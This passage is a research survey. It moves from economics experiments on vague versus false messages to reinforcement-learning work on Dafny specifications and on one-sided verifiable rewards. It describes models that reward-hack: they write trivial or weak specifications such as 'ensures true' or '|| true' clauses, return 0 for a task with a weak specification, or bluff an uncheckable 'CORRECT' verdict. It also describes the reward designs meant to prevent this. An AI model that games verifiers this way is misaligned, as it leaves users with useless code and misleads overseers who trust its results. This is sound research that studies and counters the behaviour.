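Outside these games people can also lie, so they may use a vague message in place of either a lie or the exact truth. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) tested this in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, with 96 people at Tilburg University who played in pairs for 21 rounds. In each pair, a leader learned whether a joint project had a low, intermediate or high value and decided whether to contribute. In two of the three versions of the game, the leader also sent a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's decision and any message before deciding whether to contribute.

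The leader has a reason to hide the value when it is intermediate. In that case, each player earns 90 points if both contribute, but a follower who holds back earns 100 and leaves the leader with 30. When the value is high, a follower earns 180 by contributing and 160 by holding back. A follower who sees the leader contribute and thinks the two values are equally likely expects 135 points from contributing and 130 from holding back. So the follower should contribute if unsure, but not if they know the value is intermediate.

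In one version of the game, leaders had to name a single value. In another, they could also name several values or send a blank message. They could lie in both versions. The table shows what they said when the value was intermediate.

| Leader's message | Only exact messages available | Vague messages also available |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A false exact value | 72% | 32% |
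| Several values or a blank | Not available | 40% |

The share of exact lies fell by 40 percentage points, and the share of exact truths did not change. Overall, vague messages replaced lies rather than exact truths, although different people played the two versions, so we cannot track how individual leaders changed. Serra-Garcia and colleagues explain this by a moderate dislike of lying. Most leaders will lie if they have to, but many prefer to conceal the value without saying anything false.

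Leaders were less careful to conceal that they were withholding information. When the value was high, they specifically said it was high 78% of the time, so a vague message meant the value was probably not high. Followers largely overlooked this. After the leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", 71% of followers also contributed, although they would have earned more on average by not contributing. After a blank message, 79% contributed, but this was not a mistake because they would have earned about the same either way.

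When leaders could be vague, followers seem to have copied what the leader did and largely ignored the messages, so it is too simple to say that vague wording fooled them. In that version, 74% of followers contributed even after the leader contributed and stated exactly that the value was intermediate, compared with 33% when all messages were exact. Each version had only four separate groups of players, so the comparison is imprecise.

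*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) tested more directly whether people use vagueness to persuade, in a larger experiment with 500 senders and 500 readers recruited online. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Half the senders wrote both a number and a phrase such as "it is probable", then chose which one to send. When the researchers paid senders for the accuracy of the reader's guess, only 14% preferred the phrase. When they paid senders for a high or a low guess instead, that share rose by 25 percentage points.

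The other half of the senders chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide, such as "between 55 and 65 percent", because words differ from numbers in many ways besides precision. A motive to persuade made these senders 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range, which suggests that imprecision itself was a large part of the attraction. Someone who knows that the chance is 57% would be lying if they said 60%, but could defend "between 55 and 65 percent" as true.

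Most senders were reluctant to misstate a number. Even when they had a motive to persuade, 76% of the numbers they gave were within 3 points of the truth. Senders who preferred phrases skewed their phrases further in their own favour than their numbers. Readers still guessed 22.7 points higher when the sender was paid for a high guess than when the sender was paid for a low one. Telling readers how the sender was paid did not make them discount the messages enough.

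Thaler and colleagues repeated the experiment with academics who described the results of research papers to government policymakers. A motive to persuade made the academics 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and the policymakers then estimated the effects to be 22% larger. The preference for vague wording therefore also appears outside games about coloured balls, and professional readers do not fully correct for it.

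### When vagueness makes messages more accurate

Allowing vague messages may help readers if senders use them instead of lying. Wood (2022), in *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, found evidence of this in an experiment with 42 students at Clemson University. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message, and the reader then chose a number. The reader earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the reader chose a number 2 above it. Senders could lie without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

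In the basic version, senders could only send exact messages such as "The state is 3". In the other version, they could also choose "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". Fully rational players would communicate nothing in either version, because senders would have a reason to misuse any message that a reader believed.

Real players did communicate, but they exaggerated a great deal. When they could send only exact numbers, 51% of all messages were "5", and senders with a number below 5 told the truth only 15% of the time. When they could also send ranges, 45% of messages were ranges, and 57% of those were true. The average distance between the true number and the message fell from 1.52 to 1.22, counting each range as its midpoint.

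The exact messages became more accurate too. The average true number when senders said "4" rose from 2.53 to 3.36, and when they said "5" it rose from 3.28 to 3.58. Wood's explanation is that some senders switched from false exact numbers to ranges. A sender with a 1 who would otherwise have said "4" may now say "1, 2 or 3", which is true but still suggests a higher number. Those who still say "4" therefore have higher numbers on average.

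Readers also trusted messages more. After a "5", their average response rose from 3.47 to 3.79, still about 0.2 above the true average. Their trust rose not only because they had noticed the improvement. Wood fitted a model of how many steps ahead players think and estimated that they reasoned less deeply when there were more messages to consider, which makes readers more trusting. The model also suggests that about a quarter of players moderately disliked lying, but that this alone explains only a limited part of the improvement.

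The experiment was small, and about half of the rounds with ranges came from a variant in which some senders saw only a range. Wood combined the data because players' choices were indistinguishable in the two variants. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* provides some support. It let senders write free text, which improved efficiency, although senders benefited more than readers.

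Wood points out that his result reverses in games where every message must be true. The results differ because of what senders do when they cannot be vague. In Munich, a sender with a 1 who could not name a range had to tell the truth or stay silent. At Clemson, a sender in that position could say "5", and "1, 2 or 3" gives the reader better information than that lie. Requiring exact answers therefore seems to help readers mainly when something also stops senders from giving false ones, as the rules did in Munich. Nothing stopped them in Tilburg, and most leaders who had an intermediate value to hide and could not be vague lied.

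## Program specifications that are proved but say little

A proof checker can stop a language model from making false statements about a program, much as the rules in Munich stopped senders from lying. But a statement it accepts may still be as vague as "0 to 5". Two research groups have used such a checker to train models that write these statements, and both had to stop the models from proving statements from which a reader would learn almost nothing.

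### What a proof establishes

In Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research, programmers write a program's formal specification next to its code. A precondition, which begins with "requires", limits the inputs that the specification covers. A postcondition, which begins with "ensures", limits the outputs that the program may give for those inputs. Dafny's verifier translates the code and specification into logical statements, which an automatic theorem prover then tries to prove. The prover often needs hints, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. A successful proof covers every input that the precondition allows, whereas a program can be judged CORRECT from tests without proof that it is.

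A proof can show that a program meets its specification even when the specification requires very little. For example, the Dafny postcondition "ensures true" holds whatever the program returns. Dafny still checks that the program finishes and stays within the bounds of its arrays, but the reader learns nothing about the output.

Huang and colleagues, whose SpecRL supplied that example, illustrate the problem with a method named Max, which returns the largest number in an array (a list of numbers), or −1 if the array is empty. One specification that passes the verifier requires a non-empty array and ensures that the output is at least as large as every number in it. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the program returns 5, but the specification would also allow 14 or 100. The specification allows any output for an empty array, because its precondition excludes that case.

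Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the program can produce, and S the set of pairs that the specification allows.

- Soundness means that P ⊆ S: the specification allows everything the program does.
- Completeness means that S ⊆ P: the specification allows nothing that the program never does.

Dafny proves only that a specification is sound, meaning that it is a true claim about the program. A sound specification that is also complete is as specific as a true claim can be. A writer can weaken a specification by demanding less of the output or by covering fewer inputs, so "requires false", which covers no inputs, is as empty as "ensures true", which demands nothing of the output. A complete specification of Max has to state that the output is −1 for an empty array and that, for any other array, the output is in the array and is at least as large as every number there.

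When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's specification, not its code. If the specification of Max does not state that the output comes from the array, nobody can prove properties of the caller that depend on this fact.

A weak specification can also hide a bug. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from IronFleet, a distributed system that its developers had verified in Dafny. The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the faulty version still passed the verifier.

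### Training on proof alone

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) were among the first to use the verifier's verdict as a reward in RL. They collected 20,000 Dafny programs, most of them automatic translations from Python, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write specifications that passed the verifier. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to imitate 3,000 of these examples, then trained them with RL, using GRPO, on another 4,500 programs. Each model received code without annotations and had to return it with a specification and the hints needed for the proof.

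The first version of the reward gave credit for compiling and for passing the verifier. The models learned to leave out clauses they could not prove and to add trivial ones. One specification included the postconditions "-1.111 == -1.111" and "500 <= 5000". Another attached "|| true", meaning "or true", to a condition that looked meaningful, which made the whole clause always true. The number of clauses is therefore a poor guide to how specific a specification is.

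Models have an incentive to drop clauses because one unproved clause makes the whole specification fail. If each clause independently has a 90% chance of passing, a specification with one clause passes 90% of the time and one with five clauses only 59% of the time. Both earn the same reward when they pass, so dropping a clause raises the average reward. The incentive applies to true clauses too, because the prover sometimes fails to confirm a valid statement.

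Yan and colleagues therefore added a third part to the reward, which a model earned if its specification was at least as strong as Claude's. The verifier tests this with two implications, where R stands for the reference and G for the generated specification:

1. R's precondition ⇒ G's precondition. The generated specification must cover every input that the reference covers.
2. R's precondition ⇒ (G's postcondition ⇒ R's postcondition). For those inputs, it may not allow any output that the reference rules out.

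The weaker specification would fail both checks if the reference were the complete specification of Max, because it doesn't cover empty arrays and it allows an output of 100. A specification that rules out more than the reference can pass.

In one example, a program searches a square grid for the letter p, which marks a princess. The reference requires the grid to contain a p and ensures that the program returns its position. The model trained for proof alone ensured only that each coordinate was at least −1 and within the grid's size, which would be true wherever the princess was. The model trained with the added reward ensured that any cell the program returns contains a p, and that the program returns −1 for both coordinates only if the grid has no p, a case the reference leaves out.

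The table shows results on 512 programs that the researchers kept out of training. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of verified specifications that were at least as strong as the reference.

| Model | Training | Verified | At least as strong as reference | Share of verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B | RL, proof only | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
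| 0.5B | RL, proof and strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
| 7B | Imitation only | 53.3% | 27.9% | 52% |
| 7B | RL, proof only | 89.1% | 30.7% | 34% |
| 7B | RL, proof and strength | 78.1% | 49.8% | 64% |
| 14B | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B | RL, proof only | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B | RL, proof and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

When the 7B model was rewarded for proof alone, its pass rate rose by 36 percentage points, but the share of its specifications that matched the reference in strength rose by only 3 points. Almost all the additional passes therefore came from weaker specifications. The smallest model passed as often as the largest, so judging by pass rates alone would have made them seem equally good.

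Yan and colleagues also report that specifications kept getting weaker as training for proof alone continued. But the figures in the table are slightly above those for imitation, so presumably either strength rose early in training before it fell, or the table comes from before most of the decline.

The added reward lowered the pass rate by 7 points for the 14B model, 11 for the 7B model and 27 for the 0.5B model. It also raised the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference by 18, 19 and 9 points, respectively. The smallest model had the largest drop in pass rate and the smallest increase in strong specifications, perhaps because it could prove few of them to begin with.

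The researchers examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the added reward and classed 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unprovable and only 4 as trivial. They concluded that the model mostly struggled to write strong specifications that it could also prove. However, the count of weak specifications may be too high because it includes cases where the comparison with the reference failed to run properly.

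### Tests that a vague specification fails

A reward based on a reference specification can be only as strict as the reference, and weak references are common. Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two public collections and proved that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications, which allowed more than one output for some input. They looked for a different program that satisfied the same specification but gave a different output for the same input. Their tool uses *MutDafny* (2025), which makes small changes to a program and checks whether the changed program still passes the verifier.

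One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1, the original program returns 462. The collection's creators had labelled this specification strong.

Most of the methods came from *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), which describes its own verified specifications as incomplete. It proposes a way to prove completeness without a reference. The verifier takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's actual output. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only that output.

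This reward would be hard to earn. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed every benchmark problem, even with four attempts at each. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of answers within a group, so a group in which every answer earns zero provides no training signal.

Huang and colleagues instead measure specificity by degrees. A language model proposes inputs for a program, and the researchers run the program to obtain the correct outputs. The language model then suggests wrong outputs that a vague specification might allow. The programs always give the same output for the same input, so the wrong outputs can never occur for those inputs, and a good specification should rule them out.

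The table shows four such tests for Max. The first specification is the weak one described above. The second has no precondition and also ensures that the output for a non-empty array is one of its elements.

| Array | Correct output | Wrong output | First specification | Second specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Allows it | Rules it out |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Allows it | Rules it out |
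| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Allows it | Allows it |

The first specification scores 1/4 and the second 3/4, although both pass the verifier. The training reward had four stages. A model received 0.05 if its answer contained Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiled and another 0.30 if the code passed the verifier. The last stage added 0.50 times the specification's score, which is the share of wrong outputs it ruled out. A model that failed at one stage received nothing for the later ones.

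Without a further rule, an empty specification would earn 0.50 by passing the first three stages, while a serious one that failed the proof would earn 0.20. Even a specification that ruled out every wrong output would need more than a 37.5% chance of passing the proof to earn more on average. Huang and colleagues therefore gave no reward for trivial specifications such as "ensures true" and "requires false". They also gave none if the model changed the program or told the verifier to assume something without proof.

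The rule only partly removes the incentive to write weak specifications. A nearly empty specification, such as one that rules out only negative numbers, could pass the verifier and earn at least 0.50. A model that can rarely prove anything stronger would still do best by writing one this weak. The tests help once the model can prove specifications of different strengths, because it earns more for the stronger ones.

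### How graded tests change what models learn

Huang and colleagues compared their reward with one modelled on that of Yan and colleagues, which gave the last 0.50 only if the specification was at least as strong as the reference. The method findItem, which illustrates the difference between the two rewards, searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference specification ensures that a matching item exists if the method returns true, but it doesn't limit when the method may return false. A method that always returned false would therefore satisfy it.

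The researchers built eight tests for findItem. In two of them the method wrongly returns true, and in six it wrongly returns false.

| Specification | What it ensures | Wrong outputs ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | If the output is true, a match exists | 2/8 |
| From the model rewarded for matching the reference | The same, and the output is true if the first item matches | 5/8 |
| From the model rewarded for passing tests | The output is true exactly when a match exists | 8/8 |

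The second specification already ruled out more than the reference did, so it earned the full reward, and strengthening it further would not have increased that reward. Under the graded reward, the model could still score higher by covering matches later in the list.

The main evaluation used 232 programs from a different collection, averaging 227 lines and about six methods each. The table gives results for single attempts by the 7B model. The first two figures for verification come from the reported relative improvements.

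| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs ruled out | At least as strong as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| RL with the reference-based reward | About 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| RL with the graded tests | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

These are large relative gains from a low starting point. About nine in ten attempts by the model trained with tests still failed verification. With eight attempts per program, it passed at least once for 16.8% of programs, compared with 11.2% after imitation alone. The share of wrong outputs ruled out also appears to count specifications that did not pass the verifier, so some of the improvement in that column may come from unproved claims.

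In this experiment, the reward for specificity was accompanied by a higher pass rate, while Yan and colleagues had to accept a lower one. Huang and colleagues attribute their result to dependencies between methods. In a program with several methods, a vague specification for one can make it impossible to prove another that calls it. Vagueness is then penalized even if the reward is based only on the proof. In a program with a single method, no other proof depends on what the specification leaves out.

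The researchers also tested the 1.5B model with parts of the reward removed one at a time. With the full reward, 4.4% of attempts passed the verifier and the specifications ruled out 22.2% of wrong outputs. Without the tests, fewer attempts passed and the specifications ruled out only 19.1%.

Without the proof requirement, the specifications ruled out 29.4% of wrong outputs, but the pass rate fell below the 1.7% that imitation alone had achieved. The models had learned to claim more than they could prove. The tests contain only wrong outputs, so they would not penalise even "ensures false", which rules out every output. The proof requirement limits specifications that claim too much and the tests limit those that claim too little, so a model trained on only one of them can exploit the error it misses.

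Tests cannot prove that a specification is complete. The programs had an average of about 12 tests each, and a specification may rule out all 12 wrong outputs and still allow others. The method also works only for specifications that a computer can run as a check on a concrete input and output.

Tests of this kind can also help without training. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some postconditions that passed the verifier but were too weak, and tests exposed them. When the researchers gave the model the errors from such tests, it produced correct specifications for all four programs they tried this on.

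A complete specification describes what a program does, which may differ from what its programmer wanted. If the program is faulty, the specification describes the fault exactly. Yan and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the absolute value of a number but returns negative numbers unchanged. Their trained model wrote a specification that the output is never negative, and the verifier rejected the program. The rejection is useful to a programmer because it reveals the bug, but a reward for passing the verifier would count it as a failure and favour a specification vague enough to fit the faulty code.

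### Exploiting a weak specification in the task

In the examples so far, the models have written the specifications themselves. In other training, a model receives a specification and has to write a program that satisfies it. If the specification is weak, the model can earn the reward with a useless program, but the vagueness is in the task it was given, not in anything it wrote.

Tan (2026) found this in an experiment with a 7B model, reported in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The tasks were programming problems with specifications in Dafny. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification. On tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

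Some of the programs counted as successes did not solve their problems. In a task named Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's whole program was one line that set the result to 0. The proof was valid, but the program did not solve the problem. A reward for more specific claims would not have helped, because the model had made no claims.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification was exact, but it gave away the solution by including a function that already calculated the answer. The model just called that function.

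Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. He then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications matched the problem, did not give away too much and were not too easy. When he repeated the training on these, the average reward on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier run does not show how much that run relied on shortcuts, because the new set also had fewer easy tasks and came from more sources. Later, a larger model that could see the verifier's error messages and try up to four times solved 31.1% of tasks.

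A model that receives a good specification may still try to weaken it. Both Tan and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, prevent this by comparing the submitted specification with the original. Ma and colleagues also give credit for partial proofs, and choose the rewards so that an honest attempt always scores higher than a dishonest one:

| What the model submits | Score |
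|---|---|
| A full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A program that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

The researchers penalize a model for submitting nothing because it might otherwise stop submitting attempts when most are likely to score near zero. They also fix the list of things to prove before the model begins. Otherwise, it could get partial credit for loop invariants such as "true", which always hold but don't help prove anything else.

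With this reward, a 35B model's success rate on new coding tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% under a reward that only recorded pass or fail. But comparing against the original specification works only if the original is good. The comparison would accept the program that set the result of Cowbell Packing to 0, because that program left the specification unchanged.

Someone therefore has to write a specification that captures what the program is for. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests how much this matters when agents repair real software. Agents that wrote their own specification and proved their code against it did no better than agents without one. When the researchers supplied a correct specification for Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, the share of problems solved rose from 85.0% to 96.2%.

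## A verdict that can be checked against one that cannot

Most software has no formal specification, so programmers test it. But tests can refute the verdict CORRECT but not confirm it, which *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls "one-sided verifiability". Anyone who rewards that verdict may therefore have to take it on trust.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models under such rewards to find out when the models learn to give the uncheckable verdict even though it is false. They call this a bluff, and they call the checkable verdict on the same item honest. Under this definition, a model that merely overlooks a bug also counts as bluffing.

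### Programs and logic problems

For the code task, the researchers started from 974 short Python problems with reference solutions. They made copies of the solutions, changed one thing in each copy, such as a comparison or an index, and kept the 7,358 copies that failed a test the original passed. Half of the training prompts showed a faulty program and half showed a correct one.

The model answers either CORRECT or BUGGY, and a BUGGY answer includes a counterexample, which is a single call to the function. Suppose a function should add the numbers from 1 to n but stops at n − 1. For n = 3 it returns 3 instead of 6, so that call is a valid counterexample. The checker runs the call on both the program and the reference solution. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs normally and the program gives a different result, crashes or takes too long.

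A verdict of CORRECT earned b = 0.3 on every program, without being checked. A verdict of BUGGY earned r if it came with a valid counterexample and nothing otherwise, so it never earned anything on a correct program. The researchers varied r between runs.

The other task uses Datalog, a simple logical language of facts and if-then rules. The model must decide whether a goal follows from the facts and rules. For example, suppose the facts are A and B, the rules are "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E", and the goal is E. C follows, but E does not because D is missing. The model can prove this by listing A, B and C, because the checker can confirm that the rules add nothing to the list and that E isn't on it.

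Here the checker could verify proofs of both verdicts. A DERIVABLE verdict earned 1 with a valid proof and b = 0.6 without one. An UNDERIVABLE verdict earned r with a valid refutation (a proof that the goal does not follow) and nothing without one. DERIVABLE was therefore the bluff when the goal did not follow.

The Datalog models and one of the code models were 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and the other code model was Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers first taught them the answer format with worked examples, then trained them with GRPO on eight answers per problem. They measured p, the share of attempts at the honest verdict that came with valid evidence. Before RL, p was 0.735 for the Qwen code model.

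### When a bluff earns more than an attempt

On a faulty program, a bluff is the safe answer and an attempt at a counterexample is the specific one, so the earlier formulas for their expected advantages apply. The expected reward is b for a bluff and pr for an attempt. If k of the n answers are bluffs, the group's expected average reward is (k × b + (n − k) × pr)/n, and subtracting this average from an answer's expected reward gives its expected advantage. The attempts therefore gain if pr/b is above 1, and the bluffs gain if it is below 1.

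Suppose a group of eight contains two bluffs, with p = 0.77, r = 1 and b = 0.9. The bluffs earn a total of 1.8 and the six attempts an expected total of 4.62, so the group's expected average is 0.8025. Each bluff is 0.0975 above that average, and the attempts are on average 0.0325 below it. The ratio pr/b is 0.86, which is below 1, so training makes bluffs more common.

A valid counterexample scores higher than a bluff, but one failure can outweigh several successes. If five of the six attempts succeed, the group's average is 0.85. Each success is 0.15 above it and the failure is 0.85 below it, so the attempts have a total advantage of −0.10. The total is positive only if all six succeed, which happens 21% of the time if the attempts are independent.

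### The pull from correct programs

This comparison leaves out the correct programs, for which CORRECT is the right verdict and the only one that receives any reward. Training on them pushes the model towards answering CORRECT, and because the same network judges every program, it does the same on faulty ones.

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. A group changes the verdict only if it contains both answers, so its expected push is proportional to h(1 − h). This product is 1/4 when the model is undecided (h = 1/2) and 0 when it always gives the same verdict. The push is also proportional to the reward for BUGGY minus the reward for CORRECT, which is pr − b on a faulty program and −b on a correct one.

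Let F be the sum of h(1 − h) over the faulty programs and C the sum over the correct ones. Let s measure how strongly an update on correct programs moves the verdict on faulty ones, relative to an update on other faulty programs. The net push towards BUGGY on faulty programs is then proportional to

F × (p̃r − b) − s × C × b

where p̃ is the success rate weighted by h(1 − h), so that programs on which the model is undecided count most. Dividing by F × b shows that the push is positive when

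p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × C/F

On Datalog, κ is also multiplied by c/b, where c is the reward the model loses by wrongly answering UNDERIVABLE. This loss is about 1, because the model usually could have given a valid proof instead.

For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and C/F was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was 0.67, lower than the plain rate of 0.735, so the condition amounts to pr/b > 2.1. We can see why the threshold is close to 2 by imagining a model that can't tell faulty programs from correct ones. It would get b by always answering CORRECT and pr/2 on average by always answering BUGGY, so BUGGY would bring a higher reward only when pr/b is above 2.

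As the model becomes more certain about the correct programs, C shrinks and κ falls towards 0. A run with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore move towards bluffing at first and recover later. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of faulty programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then climbed to 39% by step 100. When the researchers trained the coder on faulty programs alone, which makes κ zero, the share didn't dip and was 92% after ten steps. But the coder then had no reason to call anything correct, and by step 30 it called every correct program buggy.

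### Seven measured thresholds

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple threshold, pr/b = 1, in seven conditions. They first "sharpened" some Datalog models with RL that rewarded only valid proofs and refutations, which raised p. Depth is the number of levels in a proof. The table shows the ratios closest to the threshold at which every run collapsed into bluffing or every run stayed honest.

| Task | Model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
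|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog | Depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog | Depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog | Depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog | Depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code | Qwen coder, 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention | Qwen, 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. The evidence is less precise for code, because the runs at 1.25 were still recovering when training ended. Most entries in the last two columns also come from only one or two runs.

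In the depth-3 models, the same reward had opposite effects. With r set to 1.39 times b, pr/b was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the sharpened one. None of the three runs from the original model survived, while all three from the sharpened model did. A developer who measures p before training can therefore roughly predict whether a reward will encourage bluffing.

In the abstention condition, the model gets the certain reward for saying "I don't know", and collapse means that it says this even when it knows the answer. The model solved grade-school maths problems, earning 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and makes the reward b = λ for abstaining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. If p is the probability of a right answer, setting pr/b to 1 gives a threshold penalty of λ = p/(1 − p), which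 is 2.34 for this model.

At a quarter of that penalty, the model declined 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before RL. At 1.25 times the penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if accuracy is above 75%. The model's accuracy began at 70% but passed 75% within 40 steps, and the model still answered 94% of problems at the end.

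### Paying at random

The abstention run and the depth-2 Datalog model both survived slightly below the threshold, and in both cases the model had improved at the task during training. To test whether the checker causes this improvement, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery on Datalog. The lottery gave a reward of r with probability p to each answer of UNDERIVABLE on an underivable problem, whether or not its refutation was valid. The average reward at the start was therefore the same as with the checker, but valid refutations earned no more than invalid ones.

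The table shows how often the models answered UNDERIVABLE at the end, on new problems where it was the right answer. There were 11 pairs of runs.

| Model | pr/b | Pairs | With checker | With lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Depth 3 | 0.92 | 3 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |
| Depth 2 | 0.93 | 1 | 76% | 0% |
| Depth 2 | 0.95 | 4 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| Depth 2 | 1.07 | 1 | 94% | 87% |
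| Depth 2 | 3.00 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

At pr/b = 0.95, refutations earn more reward than bluffs on average once more than 81% of them are valid. With the checker, the share of valid refutations rose from 77% to 86–87% on fresh problems. The models still bluffed increasingly often at first, and one gave the honest verdict only 6% of the time at step 80 before it recovered. Almost all of the rise came from better refutations, and only about one point of a 12-point gain came from the model choosing easier problems.

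Training makes valid refutations more common among the attempts, but it also makes attempts rarer. The outcome therefore depends on which happens faster. If the attempts disappear first, the groups contain only bluffs, and nothing moves the model back. Arora and colleagues prove a related result, that as a model comes to give one type of outcome almost every time, the training signal that could change this shrinks towards zero.

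Near the threshold, the winner of the race depends partly on chance. A second run with the checker at 0.93 had reached only 35% when it ended. The researchers also built a simulation, which gave each depth-3 run at 0.92 a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. They recorded this prediction before the runs finished, and none recovered.

### Paying too much for BUGGY

A developer might respond by making r very large, but an update that encourages BUGGY on faulty programs also encourages it on correct ones. The table gives the results for code, mostly after 100 steps. Half of the test programs were faulty, so the last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of right verdicts.

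| Model | pr/b | Faulty programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | Before RL | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen coder | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen coder | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Qwen coder | 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Qwen coder | 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Before RL | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
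| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.25 (200 steps) | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.00 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.00 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At pr/b = 3, both models found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though this earned them nothing. The coder did worse early on, when it called only 13% of correct programs correct. The share of right verdicts was no higher than before RL, though this reward would look like the best one if judged by how many bugs the models found.

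Bottman and Oblomkov calculate from the measured spillover between the two kinds of program that the damage to verdicts on correct programs should begin at a ratio of about 2.2. Honesty rises from the start only above about 2.1, so only a narrow range of ratios should improve it steadily without that damage. On Datalog they saw almost no damage, because a valid proof of DERIVABLE earned 1, which kept the model from giving up that verdict where it was right.

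Larger models can also learn to find faults that are not there. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them only if the result passed its tests. They then asked the models to debug programs that were already correct. With training, the share of these programs left unchanged fell from 31% to 19% for a model with 4 billion parameters, from 37% to 31% at 9 billion, and from 31% to 27% at 27 billion. Their training had included no correct programs, much like that of the coder trained only on faulty ones. When the models were also rewarded for changing only the lines that needed repair, the share left unchanged rose to between 46% and 52%.

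A result in *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) resembles this problem but has a different cause. After RL, an 8B model that judges mathematical statements called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. Before RL, it often ran out of space without giving a verdict. The paper's figures imply that, of the true statements it did judge then, it called about 65% false, so the increase reflects more completed answers and not a stronger tendency to reject.

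### Paying generously first

Since success rates rise with practice, a developer can start with a generous reward and lower it later. By then, the model is better at finding valid evidence, and it has settled on the right verdict for the other items, so κ is small. The developer can lower the reward as long as pr/b stays above 1 at the model's new success rate.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then lowered the reward r so that pr/b was 1.06. At the original success rate, it would have been 0.95. The model gave the honest verdict at least 89% of the time for the next 100 steps. Bluffs reappeared in about 8% of its training answers, then became rarer again. In models trained at the lower reward from the start, the rate of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

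At depth 3, the researchers used the sharpened model as the generously trained one. It stayed at least 67% honest, while the original model fell to between 4% and 15% at the same reward. When they used the lottery for the generous phase at depth 2, the success rate did not rise. After the cut, with the checker on, that model dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%, so the check matters in the generous phase too.

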